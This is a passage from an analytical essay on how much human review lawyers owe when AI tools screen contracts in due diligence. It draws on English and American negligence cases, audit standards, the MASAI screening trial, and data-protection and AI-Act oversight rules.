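The Taskforce also says that a professional may be negligent for failing to use AI if a competent colleague would have used it. Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* gives the Taskforce's example of a solicitor who fails to advise a client to consider an AI-assisted tool for reviewing large volumes of documents. Another example is an auditor who doesn't use AI to look for fraud among more similar transactions than people could realistically review one by one.

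The solicitor in the example works in the Business and Property Courts, so the Taskforce seems to have litigation in mind. But a deal team with 1,000 contracts and time to read 150 has much the same problem as the auditor. Today the team could probably defend reading only those 150 if the client had agreed. As more firms use AI to screen the contracts they don't read, it will become harder to find a responsible body of lawyers who would leave 850 unexamined when a tool could search them in an afternoon.

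A&O Shearman's *AI liability* argues that if several tools are suitable for a task, the choice between them should be left to the professional's judgement, and that liability is likely only where the choice could make a major difference to the outcome. That seems right for a small data room, where lawyers can read everything. It is less persuasive where, without AI, nobody would look at most of the documents.

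In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American court held a whole trade to a higher standard than its own. Two tugs had lost the barges they were towing in a storm that their crews would have known about with a working radio. Few tugs carried such radios at the time, but the court held that an entire industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device. American courts give more weight to custom when they judge lawyers and doctors, so a firm that doesn't use AI isn't yet in the same position as those tug owners.

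### How the answer changes with the contract

The following three cases are hypothetical. In each, the client has agreed in writing to the plan from the section on sampling, under which lawyers read 100 key contracts in full and a random 200 of the other 900.

In the first case, no lawyer reads a contract with a packaging supplier, and the AI misses a clause in it. The supplier terminates, and finding a replacement costs the buyer £20,000. The firm is probably not negligent. On the earlier figures, half an hour's reading was worthwhile only where the possible loss exceeded about £28,000, and the client had agreed that nobody would read most of the small contracts. The firm's position would be much weaker if the team had found the same clause in the random sample, in another contract on this supplier's standard form, and treated it as a one-off.

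The firm could also lose the case because of how it worded the report. If it wrote "None of the supplier contracts contains a change-of-control clause", it made a false statement about contracts that nobody had read. It could truthfully have written "The AI search found no change-of-control clause in these contracts, and no lawyer has read those listed in Schedule 4", which would also have shown the buyer what it still didn't know.

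In the second case, the missed clause is in the contract with the target's largest customer, and losing that customer costs the buyer £2 million. The AI filed the contract as general correspondence, so the team left it off the list of key contracts. The firm will find this very hard to defend, because the team could have seen from the target's revenue figures that a contract with this customer had to exist, and looked for it. The client's agreement to the sampling plan doesn't help the firm, because the plan said that lawyers would read the key contracts.

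If the plan had instead left the largest customer's contract to random sampling with everything else, the firm could say that it did exactly what the client agreed to. But lawyers must also use reasonable care when they propose a plan, and the buyer could fairly reply that it relied on them to say which contracts were too important to leave to chance. That reply would be weaker from an experienced buyer with its own legal department than from a first-time buyer.

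A lawyer might also read the customer's contract in full and still miss the clause. Competent people make mistakes, and a court shouldn't treat every mistake as negligence. The firm has a reasonable defence if the right was in an obscure definition that two careful readers might have overlooked, but almost none if the clause was headed "Change of Control".

In the third case, the AI marks a scanned contract as unreadable, and nobody follows up. The contract later turns out to contain a termination right. The firm can't blame the AI, because the tool worked and flagged the problem. A competent lawyer would have opened the scan, asked the seller for a better copy, or told the buyer about the gap. The sampling plan is no defence either, because it let the lawyers rely on the AI's search of the smaller contracts, and the AI never searched this one.

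The firm might still have a defence if the contract was trivial, or if the seller uploaded the scan the night before signing. Even then, the firm could have listed the file as unread in its report, which takes a minute. The buyer could then have asked the seller for a specific warranty about the contract.

### Whether a better review would have found the clause

The buyer has to prove that the firm was careless and that, more likely than not, the buyer would have avoided the loss if the firm had been careful. Random samples make the second point hard to prove.

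Now suppose the firm checks the AI's flags but doesn't sample the 944 unflagged contracts. The AI has missed five clauses in them, including one in a contract with a mid-sized customer, who terminates the contract. Experts agree that a competent firm would have read a random 300 of the 944, but that nothing about this contract called for reading it in full. As the section on sampling showed, such a sample would have had a 32% chance of including it. The firm was negligent not to sample, but a proper sample would probably have missed the contract anyway, so on this reasoning alone the buyer loses.

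A medical case, *Hotson v East Berkshire Area Health Authority* (1987), supports the same conclusion. A hospital negligently delayed treating a boy who had fallen from a tree. Prompt treatment would have given him a 25% chance of avoiding a permanent disability. The House of Lords awarded him nothing for that lost chance, because the disability would more likely than not have happened even with prompt treatment.

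The buyer could only get past 50% by this route if a competent firm would have read at least 473 of the 944 contracts. That is a large amount of reading to demand for routine contracts. A firm that draws no sample at all might therefore escape liability for most of the clauses it misses, which is hardly an incentive to sample. (Its regulator could still discipline it.)

But a competent team also reacts to what it finds. Any missed clause in the sample should have widened the review, and this can change the result:

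- In 32% of cases, the sample includes the customer's contract.
- In another 53%, it doesn't, but it includes at least one of the other four contracts with a missed clause.
- In the remaining 15%, it includes none of the five, and the team learns nothing.

The buyer's overall chance passes 50% if the wider review would have led the team to the customer's contract in a little over a third of the cases in the second group. How often it would have done so depends on why the AI missed the clauses. If all five said "a transfer of a controlling interest" instead of "a change of control", the team would have searched for those words and almost certainly found the customer's clause. If one clause was on a badly scanned page and another was in an oddly worded schedule, finding one would have done little to help the team find the other.

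A court is unlikely to decide the case on these percentages alone, because English judges are wary of bare statistics. The judge would want to see the five clauses and hear what a competent team would have done after finding one of them. The calculation also assumes that lawyers recognise every clause they read.

A claim that the firm should have used AI is easier to prove on this point. Suppose lawyers read 150 of 1,000 contracts, and the missed change-of-control clause was in one of the other 850. A suitable tool that finds 90% of such clauses would probably have found it. The claim is strongest when the clause has ordinary wording, because an average recall of 90% is weak evidence that the tool would find an unusually worded one.

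### Missing records and reruns

The buyer may not know whether the firm drew a sample, which version of the tool it used, or what question it asked. Mandagere describes a principle that can help. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), a seaman's hearing-loss claim, the employer had never measured the noise on its ships. The Court of Appeal said that if a defendant's breach of duty makes something hard to prove, a court should judge the claimant's evidence benevolently and the defendant's critically. The Taskforce suggests that courts might apply this principle where a professional should have made a written record of a decision about an AI output's reliability but didn't.

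In our example, if a firm kept no record of why it trusted the tool, the judge might be more willing to accept that a proper sample would have exposed the problem. But the principle helps with gaps in the evidence, so it can't raise a documented 32% to 51%.

The parties can also experiment. Mills & Reeve explains that experts could review the prompts and generate different scenarios to work out how the AI reached its output. They might ask the AI the original question about the same contract 50 times, then try a better question. If the AI then finds the clause nearly every time, the buyer has good evidence that more careful preparation would have prevented the loss. This works only if the firm kept the exact question and the vendor hasn't replaced the model since.

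English law has two exceptions to the usual rule on causation, and the Taskforce thinks courts could extend both to AI, but neither seems likely to help our buyer. *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002) allowed workers with an asbestos-related cancer to succeed by proving that an employer had materially increased their risk, because science couldn't establish which exposure had caused the disease. A&O Shearman notes that courts haven't applied this exception outside personal injury. The other exception, material contribution to damage, applies when several wrongdoers contribute to the same harm, whereas our buyer is suing one law firm over one unread contract.

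### How much the buyer can recover

Even if the review had caught the clause before signing, the buyer would have had to act on it, and others, such as the seller, would have had to respond. English courts apply a different test to each step, following *Allied Maples v Simmons & Simmons* (1995). In that case, solicitors had failed to warn a buyer about liabilities under old leases that came with one of the companies it was acquiring. The Court of Appeal held that the buyer had to prove it would probably have tried to renegotiate, but only had to show a real and substantial chance that the seller would have agreed. Its damages would depend on the size of that chance.

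Suppose our buyer proves that it would have asked the largest customer for consent, and the court puts the chance that the customer would have agreed at 60%. The buyer recovers 60% of its £2 million loss, or £1.2 million. It might also recover something for the chance that it would have got a lower price if the customer had refused. If the court put the chance of consent at 40%, the buyer would still recover £800,000.

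American courts tend to be less generous to a buyer who had only a modest chance of a better result. In *Viner v. Sweet* (2003), the Supreme Court of California held that clients who sue over a badly handled transaction must prove that they would have had a better result without the malpractice. Under that rule, a buyer with a 40% chance in principle recovers nothing, while one with a 60% chance can claim the whole loss.

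The loss must also be one that the lawyers were supposed to protect the buyer from. The leading case is *Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton* (2021). The auditors had wrongly advised a building society that it could use hedge accounting, which made its business model look less risky to its regulator than the rules allowed. When the mistake was discovered, the society had to pay more than £32 million to close its interest-rate swaps. The Supreme Court held that the purpose of a duty, judged objectively, determines which losses fall within it. The society had wanted to know whether it could use hedge accounting in order to carry on that business, so the cost of closing the swaps fell within the auditors' duty. The society recovered only half of that cost because its own management had also been at fault.

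Suppose our buyer loses £2 million because the customer leaves and another £5 million because demand for the target's products collapses. It can probably claim the £2 million, subject to the 60% calculation, but not the £5 million, even if it would never have bought the company had it known about the clause. It hired the lawyers to find legal risks such as the customer's right to terminate, and they didn't advise it on future demand.

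The buyer's own conduct could reduce the damages further, as the building society's did. If the customer had told the buyer's sales director that a change of owner would be a problem, and the director never told the lawyers, a court might well divide the blame between the buyer and the lawyers.

### When a lender or an insurer relies on the report

A bank that lent money for the purchase may also lose money when the customer leaves. Because the bank wasn't the lawyers' client, it has to show that they took on responsibility to it. A reliance letter, in which the firm agrees that the bank may rely on the report, normally establishes that responsibility, while a non-reliance letter is meant to rule it out. Without either letter, the bank has a difficult case. In *Steel v NRAM* (2018), a borrower's solicitor carelessly emailed a lender false information about its security. The UK Supreme Court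 held that she owed the lender no duty of care, because it could easily have checked the facts in its own files.

New York's courts also ask how close the relationship was. In *Prudential v. Dewey Ballantine* (1992), the state's highest court accepted that a borrower's lawyers owed a duty to a lender to whom they had addressed a formal legal opinion, but found no breach.

A reliance letter can cause trouble if the buyer and the bank care about different things. The buyer may be content to leave 700 contracts unread because it knows the industry and plans to replace most suppliers anyway. The bank may depend on those suppliers for the cash flow that repays the loan. The firm should therefore describe the AI search and the sample in the report itself, because the bank may never see the engagement letter.

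A missed clause can also lead to a dispute with a warranty and indemnity insurer. Suppose the seller warranted that no material customer could terminate because of the sale. The missed clause makes that warranty false, and the buyer may prefer to claim under the policy rather than sue its lawyers. These policies usually exclude problems that the buyer's deal team already knew about. If the AI never found the clause, nobody knew about it, but if the AI flagged it and a reviewer deleted the row by mistake, the insurer might argue that the team did know. The result would depend on how the policy defines knowledge, and many policies require that named people were actually aware of the problem.

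Insurers also tend to exclude subjects that the buyer didn't investigate, so they may well exclude or ask about 700 contracts that no lawyer read. Under the Insurance Act 2015, a business that buys insurance governed by English law has to make a fair presentation of the risk, including what a reasonable search would have revealed, so the buyer shouldn't hide that no lawyer read them. After paying a claim, the insurer may be able to take over the buyer's rights and sue the law firm, unless the policy waives this right.

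### Agreeing the level of review in advance

A firm can avoid much of this uncertainty with a clear engagement letter. For our data room, the relevant part might read:

> We will read the 100 contracts in Schedule 1 in full. We will use an AI tool to search the other 900 for the ten types of clause in Schedule 2, check every clause it reports against the contract, and read 200 of the 900 chosen at random. No lawyer will read the remaining 700. If we find a missed clause in the sample, we will look for similar ones and tell you if this will increase our fee. Even if we find none, about 11 of the unread contracts could still contain a missed change-of-control clause.

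The figure of 11 comes from the same kind of calculation as the limit of seven in the section on sampling. Because the client can see what it is giving up, it can pay for more reading, move a contract into Schedule 1, or accept the risk. Without the last two sentences, the client would probably assume the sample makes the review nearly complete.

A materiality threshold needs similar care. If the letter excludes contracts worth less than £100,000 a year, the AI can still search them at little expense, but the parties should agree what happens when it finds something. A software licence that costs £5,000 a year may be essential to the target's main product, so the threshold should have an exception for contracts the business can't easily replace.

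The firm should also disclose its use of AI. According to Legal Futures, the Taskforce says professionals must be able to explain to clients, at least in broad terms, how the AI they intend to use works. A client may then forbid it or allow it only on conditions. But Mandagere reports the Taskforce's view that merely telling a client about the AI is no defence for a firm that fails to use reasonable care and skill.

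A sentence such as "we use AI, which can make mistakes, and accept no responsibility for its output" would probably protect the firm less than it hopes. The firm would still be promising the same work while disclaiming responsibility for doing it badly. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, an English firm can exclude or limit liability for financial loss caused by its negligence only if the term is reasonable. "No lawyer will read these 700 contracts" is much more likely to protect the firm, because it describes the job the client is paying for. A court could still look beyond the wording if the firm never explained what it meant.

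Law firms commonly cap their total liability in commercial work, and a court is more likely to find the cap reasonable if an experienced client negotiated it. English firms usually set the cap no lower than the insurance their regulator requires, which is £3 million per claim for companies and limited liability partnerships. If a lender also relies on the report, the firm will generally want one cap to cover both the lender and the buyer.

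American lawyers have less freedom to cap their liability. The ABA's model rules forbid them to limit malpractice liability in advance unless the client has an independent lawyer for that agreement, and New York forbids it even then. Because an American firm may have no cap, it has more reason to agree on a precise scope for the review.

### What professional indemnity insurers are being told

Law firms carry professional indemnity insurance, which pays negligence claims against them. Dimitrova says many insurers already ask firms about their use of AI. The advice insurers receive from their own lawyers is still fairly general. Browne Jacobson tells insurers to consider how willing they are to cover professionals who use AI, and whether their policy wording protects them. Clyde & Co, writing about healthcare, warns of "silent AI", meaning policies that neither clearly cover nor exclude losses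 from AI-assisted decisions. Neither firm suggests how much human review an insurer should demand.

Silent AI is a smaller risk in the compulsory part of an English law firm's insurance. The SRA's minimum terms for that part require cover for civil liability from legal practice in general, so an insurer can't simply exclude mistakes involving AI. Insurers have more freedom in the additional layers that large firms buy above the minimum. A firm that advises on a £200 million acquisition and reads only part of the data room should check how those layers treat AI mistakes before it relies on them.

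An insurer would learn much more about the risk it is taking on by asking how a firm tests for clauses the AI missed, and what the firm did the last time it found one, than by asking only whether a human reviews the output. The answer to that last question tells the insurer very little, because a firm can say yes even if its reviewers spend four seconds on each finding.

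## How other professions judge checks on automated analysis

A court or insurer that has never judged an AI-assisted due diligence review can look at fields with longer experience of similar problems. Auditors sign off accounts after testing a fraction of the transactions behind them. Banks that sell new securities to the public answer for statements about a company they don't run. In breast screening, software can now help decide how many radiologists look at an image. Under data protection law, it matters whether the person who approved a computer's decision really considered it. Each field has had to settle who checks, when they must check more closely, what evidence they need, and what happens if the check fails.

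### How auditors treat what they don't test

An audit gives reasonable assurance, not certainty, that a company's accounts contain no material misstatement, meaning one that could influence the people who rely on them. ISA 320, the international standard on materiality, mentions 5% of pre-tax profit as a possible limit for a manufacturer. Deal lawyers use materiality thresholds too, but usually apply them to one contract at a time, whereas auditors also add up the small errors. If a buyer's lawyers ignore every contract worth less than £100,000 a year, they could miss that fifty customers paying £90,000 each have the same right to terminate, which puts £4.5 million of annual revenue at risk.

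ISA 530, the auditing standard on sampling, requires auditors to investigate the cause of every error they find in a sample and, when they test amounts, to project the errors to everything they didn't test. They may treat an error as an anomaly only in extremely rare circumstances, and only after further work has made them highly certain that it is not typical. A deal team that followed the projection rule and found one missed clause in a random sample of 200 from 900 contracts would have to assume that the 900 contained four or five missed clauses.

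The standard also describes a sampling method that would suit a data room, with each item's chance of selection depending on its value. Suppose the 900 contracts are worth £90 million a year in total and the team wants to read 200. It can list the contracts in order, count through their combined value, and pick the contract containing every 450,000th pound. Any contract worth £450,000 or more is certain to be selected, while one worth £4,500 has a 1% chance. The team would need to adjust for these unequal chances before estimating recall. A cheap software licence that the business can't replace would still need to be on the list of key contracts.

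Auditors also distinguish between testing for overstatement and testing for understatement. To check whether a company has invented a debt, they start from the recorded debt and look for the invoice. To check whether it has left one out, they must start elsewhere, such as with payments made after the year end. A source check in due diligence tests only for overstatement, because it starts from what the AI recorded.

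American audit rules come closest to addressing our 944 unflagged contracts. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024) deals with software that can search every transaction in an account and may flag hundreds of them. Auditors must investigate the flagged transactions. When they select specific items for testing, they must also determine whether there is a reasonable possibility that the remaining items contain a material misstatement and, if so, do further work on those items. A lawyer who checked only the 56 flags in our data room would have met only the first requirement.

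According to the PCAOB, these rules apply to audits of financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so many companies' 2026 accounts will be the first they cover. The rules deal with data analysis in general and do not address questions specific to AI. Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting* reports that in spring 2026 one board member was still inviting comments on whether to update the standards for AI. In September, the board's chair, Jim Logothetis, said that AI can do only part of an auditor's job (Hood, 2026, *PCAOB's Logothetis*).

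### Two worked examples from the UK's audit regulator

The UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) went further in its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), published on 30 March. The FRC calls the guidance the first of its kind from any audit regulator (*Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies*, 2026). It sets no fixed amount of human review. A firm should decide how much is needed based on how well the tool did in tests, how the audit will use the output, what risk of error remains, and how much harm an unnoticed error could do.

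Two of the FRC's examples seem to contradict each other. In the first, an AI summarises a company's board minutes, but the auditor still has to read them. The imaginary audit firm considers whether a more complex tool could make this unnecessary, but doubts that current models are consistent enough and decides that reading is more efficient. In the second, an AI searches a company's contracts for signs that it may have recorded revenue wrongly, such as refund rights, and gives each contract a risk score. Auditors test every contract above a certain score, but don't have to check each of the others to see whether the AI sorted it correctly.

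The second firm can accept this because the AI only selects contracts, which auditors then examine in detail. Other audit work may also cover the same revenue. The firm has tested the tool on contracts from different sectors, on varied terminology and on deliberately ambiguous cases. The auditors must check that the selection fits what they know about the company, and watch for signs that the remaining contracts are riskier than expected.

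A deal team could use the same reasoning to leave photocopier leases unread, but it wouldn't justify much more. If an AI overlooks a wrongly recorded sale, another test may still show that the revenue total is wrong, but often no other procedure would find a customer's right to terminate that the AI missed. Lawyers may also write new questions for each deal, while the auditors in the example must use questions that specialists have written and tested. The FRC says more review may be appropriate where users write their own questions, because the firm's earlier tests then give less confidence in the results.

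The FRC also warns that people can misunderstand accurate output. An auditor might ask a tool to find and summarise leases in a set of contracts, assume the result summarises the contracts in full, and never look for other obligations. A buyer could likewise mistake a table that answers ten questions about the contracts for a full summary of them.

According to the FRC, a firm may accept a higher risk of AI errors if the AI procedure still leaves less audit risk overall than the alternatives would. This reasoning also supports some use of imperfect tools in due diligence. A search with 90% recall is clearly better than no search for the 850 contracts that a deal team without AI would never have opened, but it may well be worse than a lawyer's review for a bank loan that a lawyer would otherwise have read.

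Audit firms are responsible for the result whichever tool they use, according to GRC Report's *FRC Sets Guardrails for AI in Audit While Keeping Responsibility Firmly Human*. In the United States they also face regular inspections, which have no equivalent for deal lawyers. The National Law Review's *What Directors Should be Asking About the Audit and the Auditors Now* explains that the PCAOB's inspectors choose audits by risk instead of at random, review 50 to 60 a year at the Big Four firms, and publish their observations.

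### When underwriters may rely on other people's work

An underwriter is a bank that sells a company's new shares or bonds to investors. Under section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue it if the registration statement, the main disclosure document for the offering, was materially false or incomplete. The underwriter has a defence if it proves that it investigated reasonably and reasonably believed the document was accurate. The standard for "reasonable" is what a prudent person would do in managing their own property. For sections that rest on an expert's authority, such as audited accounts, the underwriter doesn't have to investigate and only needs to show that it had no reasonable ground to doubt them.

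Lawyers also call an underwriter's investigation due diligence, but it differs from a buyer's. The underwriter has to prove that it did enough, whereas a buyer who sues its lawyers has to prove that they did too little. A buyer can also agree that nobody will read 700 contracts, but an underwriter can't make that agreement with thousands of investors who have never seen the data room.

*Escott v. BarChris* (1968) concerned a bowling-alley builder that sold bonds in 1961 and went bankrupt the following year. Its prospectus listed $6.9 million in unfilled orders, but the true figure was about $2.4 million. The underwriters and their lawyer had asked the managers sensible questions but mostly accepted the answers without checking them against the company's records. The judge held that underwriters must make some reasonable attempt to verify what a company tells them, and that how far they must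 go is "a question of degree, a matter of judgment in each case".

A brief review has the same weakness. The lawyer may ask good questions about the AI's table, but if the answers also come from the AI, nobody has compared them with the contracts.

*In re WorldCom* (2004) dealt with reliance on experts. Banks had sold about $17 billion of the telecoms company's bonds, relying on audited accounts that turned out to be fraudulent. Investors pointed out that WorldCom's reported costs for using other companies' lines were a much smaller share of its revenue than those of its competitors AT&T and Sprint. Judge Denise Cote held that an underwriter can't simply rely on an audit when there are red flags, and that a jury should decide whether the cost difference was a red flag. The banks settled for about $6 billion in total before a jury decided the question.

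An AI tool can't be an expert under the Act, because the Act requires an expert to consent in writing to being named. But the rule on red flags makes sense without the statute. Suppose the AI finds no change-of-control clause in any of the target's six bank loans. The section on brief review assumes that 90% of loans have such a clause and that the AI misses 10% of those clauses. On those figures, six blank results would occur less than once in 20,000 times if the errors were independent. A shared error is more likely, such as the software filing all six loans under the wrong document type. A lawyer who sees the six blanks and doesn't open the loans is in a worse position than one who had no warning.

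### One radiologist or two

European breast screening programmes usually have two radiologists read each mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could be used to select which mammograms need two readers. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and the AI's marks on suspicious areas.

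In 2025, Hernström and colleagues reported the number of readings and the number of cancers found at screening in *The Lancet Digital Health*. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* the main result, the number of women diagnosed with cancer after that screening and before the next one was due.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
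| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Cancers found between screenings correspond roughly to clauses the AI misses, although some of them will have grown after the mammogram. Their rate was 12% lower with AI, but that difference could be chance, since the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial still met its goal of showing that AI-supported screening was not worse by 20% or more, and it did so with 44% fewer readings. In both groups, 98.5% of healthy women had no false alarm.

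The earlier experiments on automation bias found that wrong AI suggestions mislead radiologists. MASAI is consistent with this, because the AI may have misled some readers while helping others more often. It shows that a suitable arrangement of people and software can do better overall despite that bias.

The MASAI trial supports using an AI's risk score to decide which contracts get a second reader, but it doesn't support leaving 700 of the 1,000 contracts in our data room unread by a lawyer. A radiologist looked at every image in the trial's AI group, and the average was 1.15 readings per woman. With the same design, lawyers would read all 1,000 contracts once and about 150 of them twice.

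The trial tested one AI system in one country, so even other screening programmes should be careful about applying the results. Screening programmes still have a great advantage over law firms, because the researchers could follow the women for about two years and count what each method had missed. A missed termination right may go unnoticed for a decade because the customer is happy and has no reason to use it, and the firm will assume its review was good because it hears of no problem.

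### When a human signature doesn't count

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of a loan. European data protection authorities stated in 2018 guidelines that an organisation cannot avoid this rule simply by having an employee approve every result. The human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it, even though the lender formally makes the decision.

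The UK rewrote its version of these rules in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement". The Act also permits more automated decisions than before, as long as people can contest them and obtain human intervention. Under older guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, reviewers should weigh the system's recommendation and consider all the available data. Their decisions may count as solely automated if they routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output, which would be hard to show for the associate who approved 560 findings in 40 minutes.

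These rules protect individuals, so they don't apply to a company's decision to buy another company. The British approach also relies partly on people asking for a human review, which would work badly in due diligence. An applicant who is refused a loan knows about it and can ask a human to look again, but a buyer won't contest a "not found" result that it has no reason to doubt. The human check therefore has to happen without waiting for a complaint.

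Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023) describe why such oversight is difficult. They imagine a university employee who has to catch unfair scores in a system that ranks applicants for a doctoral programme. Without help, she would have to check every case by hand, which is tedious, error-prone and hard to do for large numbers of applicants. They propose software that alerts her to possible unfairness, based on the idea that similar applicants should get similar scores. A contract team could apply the same idea with little effort. If the AI finds a change-of-control clause in one contract on a standard form but not in another on the same form, a lawyer should open both.

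As Bauer (2026) summarises it in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the human overseers of a high-risk system to be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, argues that this is a standard of capability, which regulators can't easily observe. They can see that a company assigned and trained someone, but that is little evidence that the person would catch a mistake.

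These duties were due to apply to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act from 2 August 2026. An amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July postponed them until 2 December 2027. For AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, it postponed the duties until 2 August 2028.

Even then, Article 14 won't cover ordinary contract review. Annex III doesn't list corporate transactions or due diligence. Its entry on justice covers AI used by or for judicial authorities to research facts and law and apply the law to a case, and similar uses in alternative dispute resolution. Its entry on creditworthiness covers individuals, not companies. A buyer could still fall under Annex III if it used AI on the target's personnel files to help decide whom to dismiss, because the annex includes decisions about ending employment.

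### What the level of checking depends on

| | Who checks | What triggers a deeper check | What evidence they need | What a failed check can cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | Auditors, subject to inspection | An error in a sample, or a risk in items they didn't select | Tests of individual items and, for AI, of the tool | Sanctions, a critical inspection report, a lawsuit |
| Securities offering | The underwriter and its lawyers | A red flag | Records that confirm what the company said | Damages for investors' losses |
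| MASAI | One radiologist or two | The highest AI risk score | The mammogram | A cancer that doctors find later |
| Decisions about people | Someone who can change the decision | A doubtful result or a challenge | All the relevant data about the person | An unfair decision, a fine |

The amount of checking rises with the harm a mistake could do, but also depends on whether anyone can correct it. When radiologists call a woman back needlessly, she has a few anxious days and another examination, but a tumour they miss keeps growing. Similarly, a false flag in due diligence takes up five minutes of a lawyer's time, but a missed clause may be impossible to fix once the deal has closed. The same finding therefore needs more checking just before signing than in an early look at a target the buyer may never pursue.

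Good test results can justify less checking, but only for the arrangement tested. MASAI tested the AI together with radiologists who read every image. The FRC ties approval of a tool to a particular use and lists an update that materially changes the tool's performance as a reason to approve it again. A firm that wants to leave contracts unread needs results from a review in which lawyers left similar contracts unread and someone later checked what they had missed.

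Warning signs, however, can immediately make an adequate check inadequate. Examples include an audit sample, a suspicious cost ratio or six blank loans. So a plan that was reasonable when the client agreed to it may not protect the firm if it learns something new during the review.

The effort a check takes matters most when the stakes are moderate. Underwriters had a poor excuse for not asking for the minutes or contracts behind a manager's answer, because asking takes little effort. A second reading of every mammogram takes a lot of time from radiologists, who are scarce, so Sweden had good reason to test whether women could do without it. In our data room, checking the flags takes hours and reading the unflagged contracts takes weeks, so it would be odd to apply the same rule to both.

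All four settings, however, require a competent person who can reject the output and who looks at the underlying evidence before relying on an important result. Even in the FRC's contract example, the most permissive of these cases, auditors examine every contract the AI selects. When people leave items unexamined, such as the low-scoring contracts in that example, they need evidence from testing that it is safe to do so, and they have to reconsider when something looks wrong. A lawyer who reads only the AI's table falls below this minimum, whatever the size of the deal.

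### Whether a flexible standard is fair

A standard that depends on context is hard to follow because nobody knows in advance exactly what it requires. The BarChris underwriters learned in 1968 that their 1961 checks had been insufficient. The PCAOB found that some auditors may hesitate to use data analysis because they are unsure how regulators will see it, and several commenters on its new rules asked for more guidance and examples. *How helpful is FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026), from the accountants' body ICAEW, advises auditors to start with the FRC's worked examples because the guidance takes time to digest.

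Hindsight can make a decision to limit checks look careless. The National Law Review article describes auditors who know that inspectors will judge their work with "20/20 hindsight". In an experiment on flood protection by Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), three-quarters of the people deciding in advance thought a flood was too unlikely to justify further precautions. Most of those who knew that a flood had happened thought it negligent not to have taken them. A judge who knows which of 700 unread contracts ruined the deal may likewise think it negligent not to have read it.

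A fixed rule would avoid some of this, and American tax advisers almost have one. Mondaq's *IRS Office Of Professional Responsibility Issues Introductory Guidelines On Artificial Intelligence Use* reports that guidance from June 2026 requires them to thoroughly review all AI-generated content before it goes to a client or the tax authority. Relying on a system whose logic is opaque "may be unreasonable". The review requirement is easy to understand for a letter or a calculation, but for a data room it is unclear whether "all AI-generated content" includes the 944 blanks, and a rule to verify everything has the same problem.

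People can also satisfy a fixed rule without achieving its purpose. Biewer and colleagues recall the diesel scandal. European regulators measured car emissions with a single, precisely defined test, so manufacturers could program their cars to recognise the test and switch off the emission controls the rest of the time. A law firm could have a similar problem without cheating. If it required two lawyers to approve every finding, two tired associates could both click through the table without checking it properly.

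Fixed rules also age quickly. The PCAOB began researching data analysis in 2017, proposed changes in 2023 and adopted them in 2024, but they took effect only for financial years beginning in or after mid-December 2025. The board kept the changes general so that they could adapt to new technology. If a regulator took as long to agree on how many contracts lawyers should read, it would base that number on tools that lawyers had stopped using years earlier.

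The reply to the objection about hindsight is weaker, because flexibility doesn't stop a judge from knowing the outcome. A firm can help by writing its own rules before the review starts. The FRC expects audit firms to decide centrally how prescriptive to be about the use of each tool, and suggests that they may want stricter rules where reviewers can't reliably spot the tool's errors. A firm can change its rules as soon as it gets a new model, which a regulator can't do. The client can read the rules before agreeing to the work, and a court can compare what the lawyers did with what they had planned.

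Legal regulators could publish their own worked examples to help firms judge how much review is enough. The SRA's case studies on supervision come close, but they are about supervising people. Firms would learn much more about what the regulator considers adequate from an example with 1,000 contracts, an AI search and a missed clause than from another reminder that they remain responsible.
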